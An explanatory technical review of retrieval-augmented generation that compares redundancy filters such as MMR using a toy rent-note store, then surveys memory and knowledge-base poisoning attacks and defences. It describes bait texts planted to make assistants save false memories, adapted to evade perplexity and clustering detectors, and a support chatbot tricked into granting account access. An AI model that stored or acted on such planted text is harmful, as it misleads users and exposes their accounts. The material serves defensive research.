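Pulipaka and colleagues tried some of their attacks by hand on public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi K2.6 saved it in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their experiments, which explains how Claude could score so much higher here than in the table above. The trials show that the attack works on real products, but not how often it would succeed with an untested text. The researchers also measured only whether the assistants saved the memory, not what they did later.

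Outside these experiments, Dash and colleagues list three reports as real-world incidents, involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft's systems and Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. The Amazon report comes from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and the Microsoft report describes planting lasting recommendations in an assistant's memory for profit. Pulipaka and colleagues cite the Amazon and Microsoft reports as evidence that such attacks are practical in realistic settings. This is a weaker claim than saying there is a confirmed case in which a user lost money or data because of a poisoned memory.

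Torres and colleagues mention a 2026 incident in which hackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's support chatbot into granting them access. The hackers deceived the chatbot directly, so the case shows how easily false information can steer a deployed assistant, but it isn't evidence of memory poisoning.

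## What does redundancy filtering do, and when does it help?

In the rent store, three wordings of the amount took all three places and kept the due date out of the prompt. A redundancy filter removes or demotes such repeats so that other texts can move up. This helps when the repeats keep out a text needed to answer the question. Otherwise, the texts that move up are usually worse than the ones they replace.

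### Where near-duplicates come from

Overlapping chunks are one source of redundancy. In *ARCeR*, neighbouring chunks share a fifth of their text. With an overlap of 75%, nearly every sentence appears in about four chunks, so a question that matches the sentence will match all four.

Some collections also contain a lot of repetition. *AdaGReS* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used documents about drugs, in which different sources state the same facts in the same technical terms. Other documents follow a template, such as Wikipedia's separate articles on each year's British Birthday Honours, which have very similar embeddings.

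An agent's memory can also fill with repeats simply because the agent never checks for an existing note before saving a new one. If it saves a note whenever the user mentions the rent, it will accumulate notes like A, B and C.

### Exact copies and near copies

Exact deduplication finds texts that are identical character for character. The program computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each text and keeps one text per fingerprint. This takes almost no compute and can run when the program fills the store. But changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so notes A, B and C would all stay.

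A similarity cut-off also catches rewordings. The program goes down the ranking and skips any text that is too similar to one it has already chosen. If S is the set of chosen texts and t is the cut-off, the rule is

keep d if cos(d, s) ≤ t for every s in S

With t = 0.95, the rule skips any note within about 18 degrees of a chosen one. It keeps note A, then skips B and C, whose similarities to A are 0.999 and 0.998. It also keeps D, whose similarity to A is only 0.574, and the restaurant note, E, which isn't close to A or D. With k = 3, the prompt contains A, D and E, so it includes the due date but also an irrelevant note.

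The filter needs a candidate pool larger than k. If the search had returned only A, B and C, the filter would have kept only A. The value of t depends on the embedding model, for the same reason that a minimum similarity to the query does.

### Maximal marginal relevance

Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed a more gradual rule in 1998, maximal marginal relevance (MMR). It picks texts one at a time and never excludes any outright. The next text is the one with the highest value of

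λ cos(q, d) − (1 − λ) max cos(d, s)

where the maximum runs over the texts s already chosen. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the penalty disappears and MMR gives the plain top-k ranking.

With λ = 0.5, MMR first picks note A, because there is nothing yet to penalise. The remaining notes then score as follows.

| Note | Similarity to the query | Similarity to A | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
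| B (amount) | 0.927 | 0.999 | −0.036 |
| C (amount) | 0.914 | 0.998 | −0.042 |
| D (due date) | 0.819 | 0.574 | 0.123 |
| E (restaurant) | 0.342 | 0.643 | −0.150 |

MMR picks D second. The scores of B, C and E don't change, since all three are closer to A than to D, so B comes third. The prompt then contains A, D and B, which give the amount twice and the date once, but not the restaurant.

When the weight is below about 0.38, MMR penalizes repetition so strongly that it ranks the restaurant note above B. Above about 0.82, the penalty is so weak that MMR returns A, B and C again.

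LangChain and LlamaIndex, two common toolkits for building RAG systems, both include MMR. Developers can turn it on with one setting, but Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, point out that neither toolkit comes with guidance on when to use it. Earlier studies disagreed about whether MMR helps, and Brouillette and colleagues suspected this was because some had tested candidate pools full of repeats and others had tested pools with almost none.

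### Clean and duplicated pools

They tested this with 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs two paragraphs from different Wikipedia articles. Every question had a pool of up to 100 candidate paragraphs, from which each method chose five. The researchers used a fifth of the questions to tune the methods and the rest to test them. Their main measure, here called coverage, is the percentage of needed paragraphs in the pool that reach the top five.

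To create repeats, the researchers added copies of paragraphs with the sentences in a different order, then cut the pool back to its original size. Half of the copies came from paragraphs needed to answer the question. The test is deliberately harsh because copies of a paragraph that matches the question well will also rank high.

The table's second column gives the share of pairs in the pool whose similarity is above 0.95. RNG-Score is the researchers' method.

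| Copies added, relative to the pool | Near-duplicate pairs | Plain top-k | Tuned MMR | Tuned RNG-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 79.0 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| 5% | 0.12% | 76.9 | 76.9 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 0.30% | 71.4 | 73.2 | 76.5 |
| 15% | 0.54% | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.7 |
| 25% | 1.2% | 54.5 | 73.5 | 71.7 |
| 50% | 4.2% | 53.0 | 73.9 | 68.1 |
| 100% | 14.7% | 52.7 | 74.9 | 65.4 |

MMR scores slightly lower than plain top-k on clean pools but 22 points higher on the most heavily duplicated ones. On those, plain top-k falls to 52.7, close to the 50 it would score by finding exactly one of the two needed paragraphs for every question. Copies of that paragraph then take the remaining places, as notes B and C did.

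MMR starts to outperform plain top-k when added copies make up somewhere between 5% and 10% of the pool. In a pool of 100, that is 5 to 10 copies, which produce about 6 to 15 near-duplicate pairs out of 4,950, so someone skimming the pool could easily overlook them. With ten copies, about five are of the needed paragraphs, roughly enough to fill the top five. This may be why plain top-k declines so steeply from there.

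The researchers repeated the test with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and found the same overall pattern. MMR overtook plain top-k even earlier, before the copies reached 2.5% of the pool. But on average MMR scored only 0.2 points lower than top-k on clean pools and 0.2 points higher at 2.5%, and the researchers didn't test whether the earlier crossover could be due to chance.

### What filtering costs on a clean pool

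The tuned MMR in the table could use a different weight at each level of duplication, but a developer who doesn't know how redundant the pool is has to choose a single weight in advance. In the researchers' comparison of fixed weights on clean pools, plain top-k had a coverage of 78.7. The table's last column shows how often Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, gave exactly the reference answer when given the five paragraphs.

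| Method | Coverage | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain top-k | 78.7 | 50.8% |
| MMR, λ = 0.9 | 78.0 | 50.3% |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 72.8 | 47.6% |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 58.6 | 41.6% |
| MMR, λ = 0.3 | 48.1 | 36.4% |

The weight of 0.5, which worked well for the rent question, lowers coverage by 20 points here. The rent store has only five notes, and the best alternative to another note repeating the amount was the one with the due date. A pool of 100 paragraphs always contains some that are unlike the texts already chosen, but most of those are irrelevant.

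One HotpotQA question required the articles on the 1925 Birthday Honours and on King George V. Plain top-k returned the honours lists of 1925, 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927. MMR with a weight of 0.5 kept the 1925 list and replaced the others with articles on Edward VII, George Champagne, Julius Meinl V and a Marquess of Bath. This removed the repetition but still did not retrieve the article on George V.

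Brouillette and colleagues suggest that the different facts needed for a question usually lie close together around the query, so a method that spreads out the chosen texts excludes some of those facts. Better tuning would hardly help. They calculated that even someone who knew the needed paragraphs and picked the best method and setting for every question would improve on plain top-k for only 5.8% of questions on clean pools.

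RNG-Score tries to demote near copies without pushing the other texts apart. With d(x, y) = 1 − cos(x, y) as the distance, the score of a candidate w is

score(w) = d(q, w) + Σ max(0, d(q, w) − d(v, w) + γ)

and low scores are good. The sum runs over all candidates v that are closer to the query than w is. With the margin γ at 0, w gets a penalty for each of these that is nearer to w than the query is. In the rent store, this gives 0.060 for A, 0.145 for B, 0.181 for D, 0.256 for C and 1.639 for the restaurant. The top three are A, B and D, so the date gets in.

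For the Birthday Honours question, RNG-Score put George V in fifth place. It did best in the main test until copies reached 15%, but fell behind MMR with heavier duplication. It also doesn't penalise either of two exact copies for the other's presence, because they are equally far from the query and neither counts as closer. Exact deduplication would have to remove such copies first.

### After a cross-encoder, and in other pipelines

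Many systems rerank the pool with a cross-encoder before choosing the final texts. Brouillette and colleagues tested MMR after this step, again on pools without added copies. Questions in MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA require combining several facts, while those in NQ-Open require a single fact. Recall here counts every text labeled relevant in the dataset, which for NQ-Open includes several passages with the same answer.

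| Dataset | Recall@5, cross-encoder alone | Recall@5, with MMR (λ = 0.7) | Exact answers, cross-encoder alone | Exact answers, with MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 89.6 | 84.6 | 41.0% | 38.2% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 90.6 | 71.0 | 31.3% | 25.0% |
| MuSiQue | 74.3 | 52.7 | 26.0% | 18.5% |
| NQ-Open | 23.5 | 16.3 | 33.0% | 29.7% |

MMR made every result worse, but filtering may still be necessary when the pool contains duplicates, even with a cross-encoder. A standard cross-encoder scores each text separately, so it should give copies nearly equal scores and leave them next to one another.

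In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) varied eight parts of a RAG pipeline in 167 combinations and also found that MMR tends to hurt retrieval, lowering nDCG@10 by 3.6% on average. Turning it off was one of the three single changes that improved retrieval most. They suspect that in collections about a narrow subject, passages with similar wording often support the same answer, and MMR replaces them with passages about something else.

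Redundancy filtering can affect answers less than it affects retrieval. *HYPER* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used MMR to choose 15 texts from 150 candidates for two sets of medical multiple-choice questions. A language model judged whether the retrieved texts helped to identify the right answer. With MMR, the share of questions with helpful texts fell from 30.0% to 26.4% on the first set and from 48.7% to 43.1% on the second. Average accuracy hardly changed on the first set (69.1% and 69.0%) and rose from 77.5% to 79.1% on the second. The models answered 71.0% and 78.6% of the questions correctly without retrieval, so many answers probably didn't depend on the texts.

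### Real overlap and single-fact questions

Brouillette and colleagues also produced repeats more realistically, by cutting paragraphs into overlapping 60-word windows. Each cell in the table gives the coverage without overlap, then with 75% overlap.

| Dataset | Texts needed | Plain top-k | Tuned MMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 | 78.1 → 75.0 | 77.6 → 76.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 2 | 88.5 → 87.4 | 88.2 → 91.5 |
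| MuSiQue | 2 to 4 | 74.1 → 73.2 | 76.3 → 85.0 |
| NQ-Open | 1 | 92.1 → 89.7 | 92.8 → 93.0 |

The gains are much smaller than with artificial copies, and are largest on MuSiQue, where questions need up to four paragraphs. The 75% overlap is far above the 20% in *ARCeR*, so an ordinary system would probably gain less. The measure can also overstate retrieval success, because it counts a needed paragraph as found even if the retrieved window lacks the sentence with the answer.

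Repeated texts do the most harm when a question needs several different texts. If a question needs only one, retrieving five copies of it works as well as retrieving one copy and four other texts. Brouillette and colleagues tested this on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims in which 92% of queries have a single relevant document. Neither tuned MMR nor tuned RNG-Score differed significantly from plain top-k, however many copies the pool contained. On finance questions, which typically had two or three relevant documents, the gain reached 11.3 points.

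### Filtering only when the top k repeats itself

These results suggest using redundancy filtering for some questions but not others. Brouillette and colleagues propose running a plain search first, then estimating how many distinct texts the top k contains, and switching to MMR only if that is fewer than the question needs.

The estimate is the Vendi score. The program puts the similarities between the k chosen texts into a table with k rows and k columns, divides every entry by k, and computes the table's eigenvalues μ₁ to μₖ. These are k numbers that add up to 1 and show how evenly the texts spread over independent directions. The score is

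T = exp(−Σ μᵢ ln μᵢ)

T ranges from 1, when the k texts are identical (one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0), to k, when they are at right angles to one another (each eigenvalue is 1/k). For notes A, B and C, T is 1.01. Answering the rent question takes two notes, which is more than T, so the rule applies MMR with a weight of 0.7 and returns A, D and B. Answering "How much is my rent?" takes only one note, and T is never below 1, so the rule leaves the plain top k unchanged.

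The score counts the different directions in a set of embeddings, so notes that hold different facts can still score low. Notes A and D hold both facts the rent question needs, but together score only 1.68. This toy store has two dimensions, so no set of notes can score above 2, and the rule would filter every question that needs two notes. Real embeddings have more dimensions, so scores can be higher, and the top five on clean HotpotQA pools had an average score of 3.08.

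The table shows coverage for the rule and for the two fixed policies it chooses between. The last column is the average coverage across all eight duplication levels in the experiment.

| Policy | No copies | 5% | 10% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plain top-k | 78.7 | 76.7 | 71.1 | 52.6 | 65.7 |
| Always MMR (λ = 0.7) | 72.8 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 74.6 | 73.3 |
| The rule | 78.7 | 76.0 | 72.9 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
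| Share of questions filtered | 0.7% | 15.5% | 81.0% | 92.9% | |

The rule stays close to the better policy at every level of duplication. The same holds for Qwen3.8-27B's answers. On clean pools, 50.8% were exactly right with either the rule or plain top-k. On the most duplicated pools, 47.8% were exactly right with the rule and 41.7% with plain top-k. Any threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 did about as well as the best one. With MiniLM and no new tuning, the rule gained 13.6 points of coverage on the most duplicated pools and lost at most 0.2 points on nearly clean ones.

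In these tests, the researchers took the number of needed texts from the datasets' annotations. A real system has to estimate it, perhaps by having a language model split the question into parts, and they haven't tested the rule with such estimates. On finance questions with overlapping chunks, the rule brought no significant gain at any overlap. The score also doesn't measure whether the distinct texts are the right ones. For the Birthday Honours question, MMR selected five very distinct articles but missed one that was needed.

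### A penalty that adapts to the pool

*AdaGReS* adjusts the strength of the penalty instead of turning the filter on and off. It adds up the similarities of the chosen texts to the query and subtracts the similarities between all pairs of chosen texts, multiplied by a weight β. At each step, it adds the text with the largest gain:

gain(d) = cos(q, d) − β Σ cos(d, s)

The sum runs over all the chosen texts s, whereas MMR uses only the most similar one. The process stops when no text has a positive gain or the prompt has no room for another, so the number of texts can vary from question to question.

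The weight comes from the candidate pool. If r is the average similarity to the query, p is the average similarity between candidates, and the prompt has room for about k texts, then

β = r / (p (k − 1) / 2)

A pool of similar texts gets a smaller β because every candidate in it already incurs a large penalty. In the rent store, r is 0.788 and p is 0.664 if negative similarities count as 0. With k = 3, this gives β = 1.19. *AdaGReS* picks note A, then note D with a gain of 0.138. All remaining gains are negative, so it stops with the two notes needed to answer the question.

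This result is uncertain because it depends on a factor of 2 that the paper doesn't explain. The paper's derivation leads to a denominator of k − 1, but its formula uses half of that. Without the factor of 2, β would be half as large, and note C would also be selected, with a gain of 0.015.

Peng and colleagues compared the texts chosen by *AdaGReS* with the same number chosen by plain ranking. On Natural Questions, the *AdaGReS* texts overlapped more with the reference passages throughout. On the drug documents, where they expected a lot of repetition and used fixed penalties, the improvement was consistent but limited. They explain that an embedding model not trained in the field can't reliably tell a restated fact from a different fact in similar words. A filter based on such embeddings will sometimes remove information that the answer needs.

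### What repeats do to the model's answer

A document that repeats a fact takes up one of the top-k places, but the repetition might also make the model more likely to use that fact. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* by choosing which documents the model saw instead of running a search. They used 1,900 questions about invented events, so that the models couldn't know the answers from training. Each fact appeared in a news report, a social media post, a corporate document, an encyclopedia article and a blog post. They used only documents in which GPT-4o had found the answer when reading each one alone.

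Each model received one document, five copies of it, five paraphrases of it written by a language model, or five documents of different genres. The table shows how many answers were correct.

| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
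| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% |

Copies and paraphrases mostly made no significant difference, with small exceptions in both directions. For example, the smallest model gained 3.5 points with five paraphrases, and the 3B model lost 3.3 points with five copies. Documents of different genres helped every model. The paper reports an improvement of 17% to 47%, which matches the relative gain over five copies. In percentage points, the gain is 12 to 25.

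The gain from adding genres didn't come mainly from documents that stated the answer more directly. Ross and colleagues repeated the test for Llama 3.1 8B with 252 questions whose documents never contained the answer in the expected words. The model answered 41.7% correctly with one document, 42.9% with five copies and 64.7% with documents in five genres.

They conclude that the variety of genres itself drives the gain, but the models may just need one document they can use easily, and the five genres always include an encyclopedia article. Across all four models, accuracy was 80.4% with an encyclopedia article alone and 53.2% with a social media post alone. Gemma answered 82.4% of questions correctly with an encyclopedia article alone and 80.1% with all five genres, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of questions. The three Llama models did better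 with five genres than with the encyclopedia article alone, by 2.5 to 7.1 points.

### Why the two results don't conflict

Ross and colleagues recommend that retrieval systems select for diversity, while Brouillette and colleagues found that doing so usually hurts on clean pools. The experiments replaced duplicates differently. Ross and colleagues replaced a copy with another document that they knew contained the answer. MMR replaces it with a text farther away in embedding space, which in a clean pool usually contains nothing that helps answer the question.

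Embedding distance is also a poor guide to the kind of variety that helped. A news report and an encyclopedia article about the same event may have similar embeddings, so MMR could penalise the second one even though it would help the model. A system meant to retrieve different genres would do better to record each document's type and select by that.

The two studies also measure success differently. Brouillette and colleagues mainly measure coverage, which doesn't increase when a prompt gains a second account of a fact it already contains, so it can't show the benefit that Ross and colleagues found. Their rule also misses this benefit, because it never filters when a question needs only one text. In both studies, extra copies of a text add little or nothing, so removing them is safe if something useful takes their place.

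### When the repeated notes disagree

Ross and colleagues gave each model documents that all supported the same answer, but repetition can matter more when documents contradict one another. They cite a 2026 study by Schuster and colleagues in which repeating one source word for word swayed models choosing between conflicting claims as much as agreement among several sources did. They also cite a study by Atharv Naphade, which found that paraphrased repeats could change a model's position more readily than the same number of different documents.

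With k = 3, the prompt contained the old rent twice (notes A and B) and the new rent once (note F). If the model treats repetition as confirmation, it will favor the old rent, even though notes A and B may both come from a single remark by the user.

A filter could correct this imbalance, but it could also make the results worse. The similarity between A and F is 0.9998, so a cut-off of 0.95 removes F as a repeat. The prompt then contains A, D and E, which give the old rent with no sign that it has changed. MMR with a weight of 0.5 returns A, D and F, which give the model both amounts and the date. But F scores only 0.003 higher than B for third place, so slightly different wording could have put B there instead.

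A filter that runs when the agent saves a note can do more lasting damage. If it rejects anything too similar to an existing note, the new rent never enters the store. A safer program would use similarity only to find possible repeats, then check whether the notes state the same fact. It can keep just one if they do, but it should save the new note if they differ, as A and F do. The next section covers the further problem of repeats written by an attacker.

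## Which defences keep bait text from the model?

Redundancy filters can help when an attacker floods the store with similar bait texts. Suppose the attacker adds note X at −5 degrees and two variants at −4 and −6 degrees. All three outrank every honest note, so with k = 3 the model receives only bait. A filter that skips any text with a similarity above 0.95 to one already chosen keeps only the nearest of the three, which frees two places for honest notes. It can't remove the last bait text, because it measures only how similar the texts are to one another, not whether they are true.

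### One bait text gets past a redundancy filter

When X is the only bait in the store, plain top-k returns X, A and B. The 0.95 similarity cut-off keeps X, and also keeps A because its similarity to X is only 0.906. It skips B and C as repeats of A and keeps D. The prompt now contains the true amount and due date, but also X's false versions of both.

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which subtracts a penalty for repetition, does worse here. With a weight of 0.5, it picks X first and then scores the other notes as follows.

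| Note | Similarity to the query | Similarity to X | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (amount) | 0.940 | 0.906 | 0.017 |
| B (amount) | 0.927 | 0.891 | 0.018 |
| C (amount) | 0.914 | 0.875 | 0.019 |
| D (due date) | 0.819 | 0.866 | −0.023 |
| E (restaurant) | 0.342 | 0.259 | 0.042 |

MMR picks the restaurant note second and note C third, so the only due date in the prompt is the false one. X lies so close to the query that a note similar to one is about equally similar to the other, so the reward for relevance and the penalty for repetition nearly cancel out. All the scores are therefore close to zero, and small differences decide the order. Note D is left out because it happens to lie on the same side of the query as X. In a real store with hundreds of dimensions, D might be picked.

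Both methods always pick the text nearest the query first, regardless of the layout of the notes, so neither can remove bait that ranks first.

In tests on real collections, duplicate filters also miss many bait texts because they treat them as different texts. Zou and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their poisoned collections, but the attack succeeded just as often because GPT-4 had written each bait text separately. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) also tests a filter for near-duplicates among texts retrieved with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. On Natural Questions, the filter missed 67.8% of the bait. These bait texts share a feature that makes them easy to recognise, and without it the filter missed 98.9%.

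A filter that reduced five bait texts to one would still leave much of the risk. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, gave Llama 3 8B the top five passages for 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from Natural Questions. With five bait texts per question, the false answer appeared in 96 of the model's HotpotQA answers and 92 of its Natural Questions answers, compared with 60 and 64 with one bait text. These counts include answers that mention the false answer only to reject it, and 17 of the HotpotQA answers contained it even without bait.

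### Controlling who can write to the store

The most direct defence is to keep strangers' text out of the store, or at least out of the search. This requires a record of where each text came from. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, describe such a system for companies that share one vector store. The program labels each document with its owner when it enters the store, and every chunk inherits the label. A search then returns only texts that meet two conditions:

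relevance(q, d) > θ and permission(u, d) = yes

where θ is a minimum relevance and u is the user. Without the permission check, 98% to 100% of test queries retrieved another customer's data. With it, none did, and the check added little delay. The program should apply it before ranking. If it filters afterwards, forbidden texts may already have taken most of the top-k places.

Arceo and Narsing tested leaks between customers rather than bait, but the same check could exclude bait by its source. If the rent store records that X came from an email, a program can use only notes the user typed to answer questions about rent. X then can't be retrieved, however similar it is to the question. The rule would also exclude a genuine email from the landlord announcing a rent increase. A milder rule would allow the email to be retrieved but print its source in the prompt, leaving the decision to the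 model.

Source labels don't help if an approved source is wrong or an attacker has taken over its account. There is also little evidence on how well labels work against bait. Kumar and Sahaym tested a detector that used trust in each source, but they don't count any of those results as evidence of detection because the labels in their data separated bait from honest text perfectly.

The program around the model has to label the notes in an agent's memory because, as Dash and colleagues point out, the model can't reliably tell an email from the user's own words. A cautious program could label a note as external whenever the agent saved it while an email was in the context, but this would mislabel some of the user's own remarks.

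It is hard to check a note before saving it, and Dash and colleagues found that current agents typically don't. Defences against prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in outside text, screen for instructions, so they don't catch a note such as "The rent is due on the 12th", which contains none.

### Checking the text itself

A program can also screen texts for signs that someone wrote them to be retrieved. Optimised bait often reads as nonsense, and a language model can measure this as perplexity:

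perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each word piece, given the pieces before it, and n is the number of pieces. Perplexity is low for ordinary sentences, which are fairly predictable, and high for strings of unrelated words.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a filter that rejects any passage with a higher perplexity than every genuine passage, so it removed no genuine text, and it still caught their standard bait. They also tested a limit on vector length, which can't help with MiniLM because all its embeddings have length 1. Bait adapted to evade the filters got past both, although with the length filter in place it reached the top ten for only 9.6% of queries.

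Perplexity filters are of little use against fluent bait. Zou and colleagues found that their bait was as fluent as genuine text, since it consisted of an ordinary question and a passage written by GPT-4. When Kumar and Sahaym used the small model GPT-2 to set a perplexity limit for these texts, the filter missed all of them. It missed only 6.2% of the bait in a medical collection, but the researchers had generated that bait from templates, and it read less naturally than GPT-4's prose. The filter's measured success can therefore vary widely with how the test bait was written.

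### Rewording the question or retrieving more

Rewording the question before the search might avoid a text that an attacker aimed at one exact wording. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write five rewordings of each question, the share of answers that gave the attacker's false claim fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. The effect is small because a good embedding model places two wordings of a question close together, so a text near one is usually near the other.

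Another defence is to retrieve more texts, so that genuine ones outnumber the five bait texts. In a test with k = 50, bait made up about a tenth of the prompt, but 41% of the answers on HotpotQA still gave the false claim. Newer language models may handle such mixed prompts better. The longer prompts also make every question cost more to answer, even if no one has attacked the store.

### Comparing the retrieved texts with one another

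After the search, a program can check the results for unusual patterns, such as a text that scores far above the rest. Note X scores 0.057 more than A, whereas A scores only 0.013 more than B. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that measure the gaps or the spread in the scores and refuse to answer when these are unusually large. They set the limits so that about 1% of clean questions would trigger a refusal. With one bait text per HotpotQA question, both detectors stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the false claim. With five bait texts per question, they stopped none of the 96 answers that contained it.

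The gap disappears when bait takes all five places, because similar bait texts have similar scores. The scores of X and its two variants, for example, differ by less than 0.002 from one rank to the next. Running a redundancy filter on a larger pool first might restore the gap, but only if the filter detected the bait texts as repeats. The duplicate filter above missed most of them.

Other defences look for groups of similar texts. A redundancy filter keeps one text from each group. TrustRAG, a two-stage defence, uses k-means clustering to find suspicious groups and removes every text in them. This approach is suited to attacks that use several bait texts, but honest texts can form groups too. In the rent store, the true notes A, B and C form the tightest group, so such a method could remove all three and leave X.

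RAGDefender also uses clustering. It estimates how many of the retrieved texts are bait and removes that many of the most closely packed ones. RAGuard checks whether one half of a text is much less predictable than the other and whether the text's similarity to the question is unusual. ReliabilityRAG uses a cross-encoder to find contradictions between texts, then keeps the largest set of texts that don't contradict each other.

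Kumar and Sahaym tested all of these defences on the same candidates. They used MiniLM to retrieve ten candidates per question from stores that held five bait texts for each question. Each cell gives the share of bait texts the filter missed, then the share of honest texts it removed. For TrustRAG, they tested only the clustering stage.

| Filter | Natural Questions | Natural Questions, without the telltale feature | Medical | Financial |
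|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.5% | 6.2% / 0% | 100% / 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% / 6.5% | 76.3% / 6.1% | 0% / 11.5% | 14.6% / 10.4% |
| TrustRAG, clustering | 0% / 14.9% | 7.0% / 15.3% | 0% / 1.4% | 0.9% / 66.5% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% / 2.5% | 17.2% / 11.7% | 0% / 5.5% | 8.1% / 11.9% |
| ReliabilityRAG, contradictions | 93.5% / 45.8% | 86.6% / 38.8% | 100% / 18.5% | 96.1% / 53.2% |

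TrustRAG's clustering caught nearly all the bait, but on financial documents it also removed two thirds of the legitimate texts. A likely reason is that passages from financial reports resemble one another as closely as bait texts do. RAGDefender removed far fewer legitimate texts there but missed somewhat more bait.

ReliabilityRAG did poorly, probably because up to half of the ten candidates supported the same false answer. If some of the honest texts contradicted one another, the bait could form the largest set without contradictions. The method would do better if only X were added to the rent store. X contradicts notes A, B and C about the amount and note D about the date, while the honest notes agree with one another, so the largest consistent set would leave out X. But the same rule would remove note F, which gives the correct new rent, because three older notes contradict it.

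The study is a preprint, and its comparison used only 40 questions per collection. Its most useful finding is how much the results depend on the test texts. With the telltale feature removed, 93% of the bait was still retrieved, but RAGuard's miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. Kumar and Sahaym looked at 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that at least eight had used bait with this feature, so a high detection rate in those evaluations may reflect how the bait was built. Twelve didn't report how many honest texts the defence removed at the recommended setting, so readers can't weigh detection against that loss.

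An attacker can also change bait so that a fixed limit no longer catches it. On the medical texts, a change that preserved the message raised the miss rate of TrustRAG's clustering from 0% to 82.7%, and that of Kumar and Sahaym's own trained detector from 0% to 98.6%. The detector still gave most bait texts a higher suspicion score than most honest ones. A new limit that removed 5% of honest texts would have cut its miss rate to 32.1%, but a defender who doesn't know about the change has no reason to move the limit.

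*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes a comparison of seven defences against 13 attacks in which combinations did better than single methods but still left some risk. Combining defences also removes more honest texts. If the errors of TrustRAG's clustering and RAGDefender were independent, the pair would miss 0.070 × 0.172 = 1.2% of the bait without the telltale feature and remove 1 − 0.847 × 0.883 = 25% of the honest texts. Both methods rely on clustering, so their errors probably overlap more than this, and the pair would then miss more bait but remove fewer honest texts. In the rent store, losing just note D would remove the only true due date.

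### Answering from each text separately

RobustRAG limits the effect of a bait text instead of trying to identify it. The language model answers the question separately from each retrieved text, so one bait text can corrupt only one answer. A program then combines the answers, for example by keeping the keywords that appear in enough of them.

Suppose the program requires two matching answers and the search returns X, A and B. The true amount gets two votes and passes. X's false amount and false due date get one vote each and fail, so the final answer gives the rent without a date. If the search returns X, A and D, each amount and each date gets only one vote, and nothing passes. A redundancy filter can weaken this defence because it removes the repetition that voting relies on. The rule also discards any true fact that only one note contains.

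*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) points out that RobustRAG assumes benign passages outnumber malicious ones. RobustRAG also needs extra calls to the language model, as does TrustRAG's second stage, which prompts the model to compare the retrieved texts with its internal knowledge and resolve conflicts. This can work for public facts such as a country's capital, but the model has no internal knowledge of an individual tenant's rent.

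Dahal and Xiong adapted both methods to the same set of retrieved passages and added an alternative that takes little extra compute, a warning in the prompt that some evidence might be unreliable. A language model judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. The percentages in each comparison cover only questions with clear verdicts for both methods, so TrustRAG's figure can vary slightly depending on which method it is compared with.

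| Questions and bait texts | TrustRAG | RobustRAG (keywords) | Warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 1 | 11–12% | 38% | 66% |
| HotpotQA, 5 | 10–11% | 71% | 93% |
| Natural Questions, 1 | 9% | 23% | 64% |
| Natural Questions, 5 | 3% | 57% | 91% |

TrustRAG did best throughout, and RobustRAG did much worse once bait filled the top five, as expected from its assumption. With one bait text, the warning increased the number of answers that endorsed the false claim from 35 to 61 out of 100 on HotpotQA, and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. The study doesn't establish why, and a larger model than Llama 3 8B might respond differently.

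TrustRAG's measured effect also depended on how answers were scored. When Dahal and Xiong only checked whether an answer contained the false claim, they counted 60 such answers on HotpotQA with one bait text, both with and without TrustRAG. The defence had removed the claim from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others. When people read those 40 pairs, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the additions. In the other 14 additions, the model had mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting the evidence.

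The defences' effect on accuracy when there is no bait is less certain. On 200 Natural Questions items without bait, the judge marked 92 undefended answers as correct. With RobustRAG's keyword method, 56 of these stayed correct, 17 became wrong and 19 were unclear. With TrustRAG, the judge couldn't determine whether 139 of the 200 answers were correct. Dahal and Xiong therefore leave open whether TrustRAG preserves useful answers or avoids false claims partly by being vague. They also tested their own adaptations of the two methods, which may perform differently from the originals.

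### Reading the model's internal signals

Even after a bait text reaches the prompt, a program may be able to detect its effect. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) recorded a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a prompt. They did this at the last word piece of the input, just before the answer begins, for both correct answers based on accurate texts and false answers based on bait.

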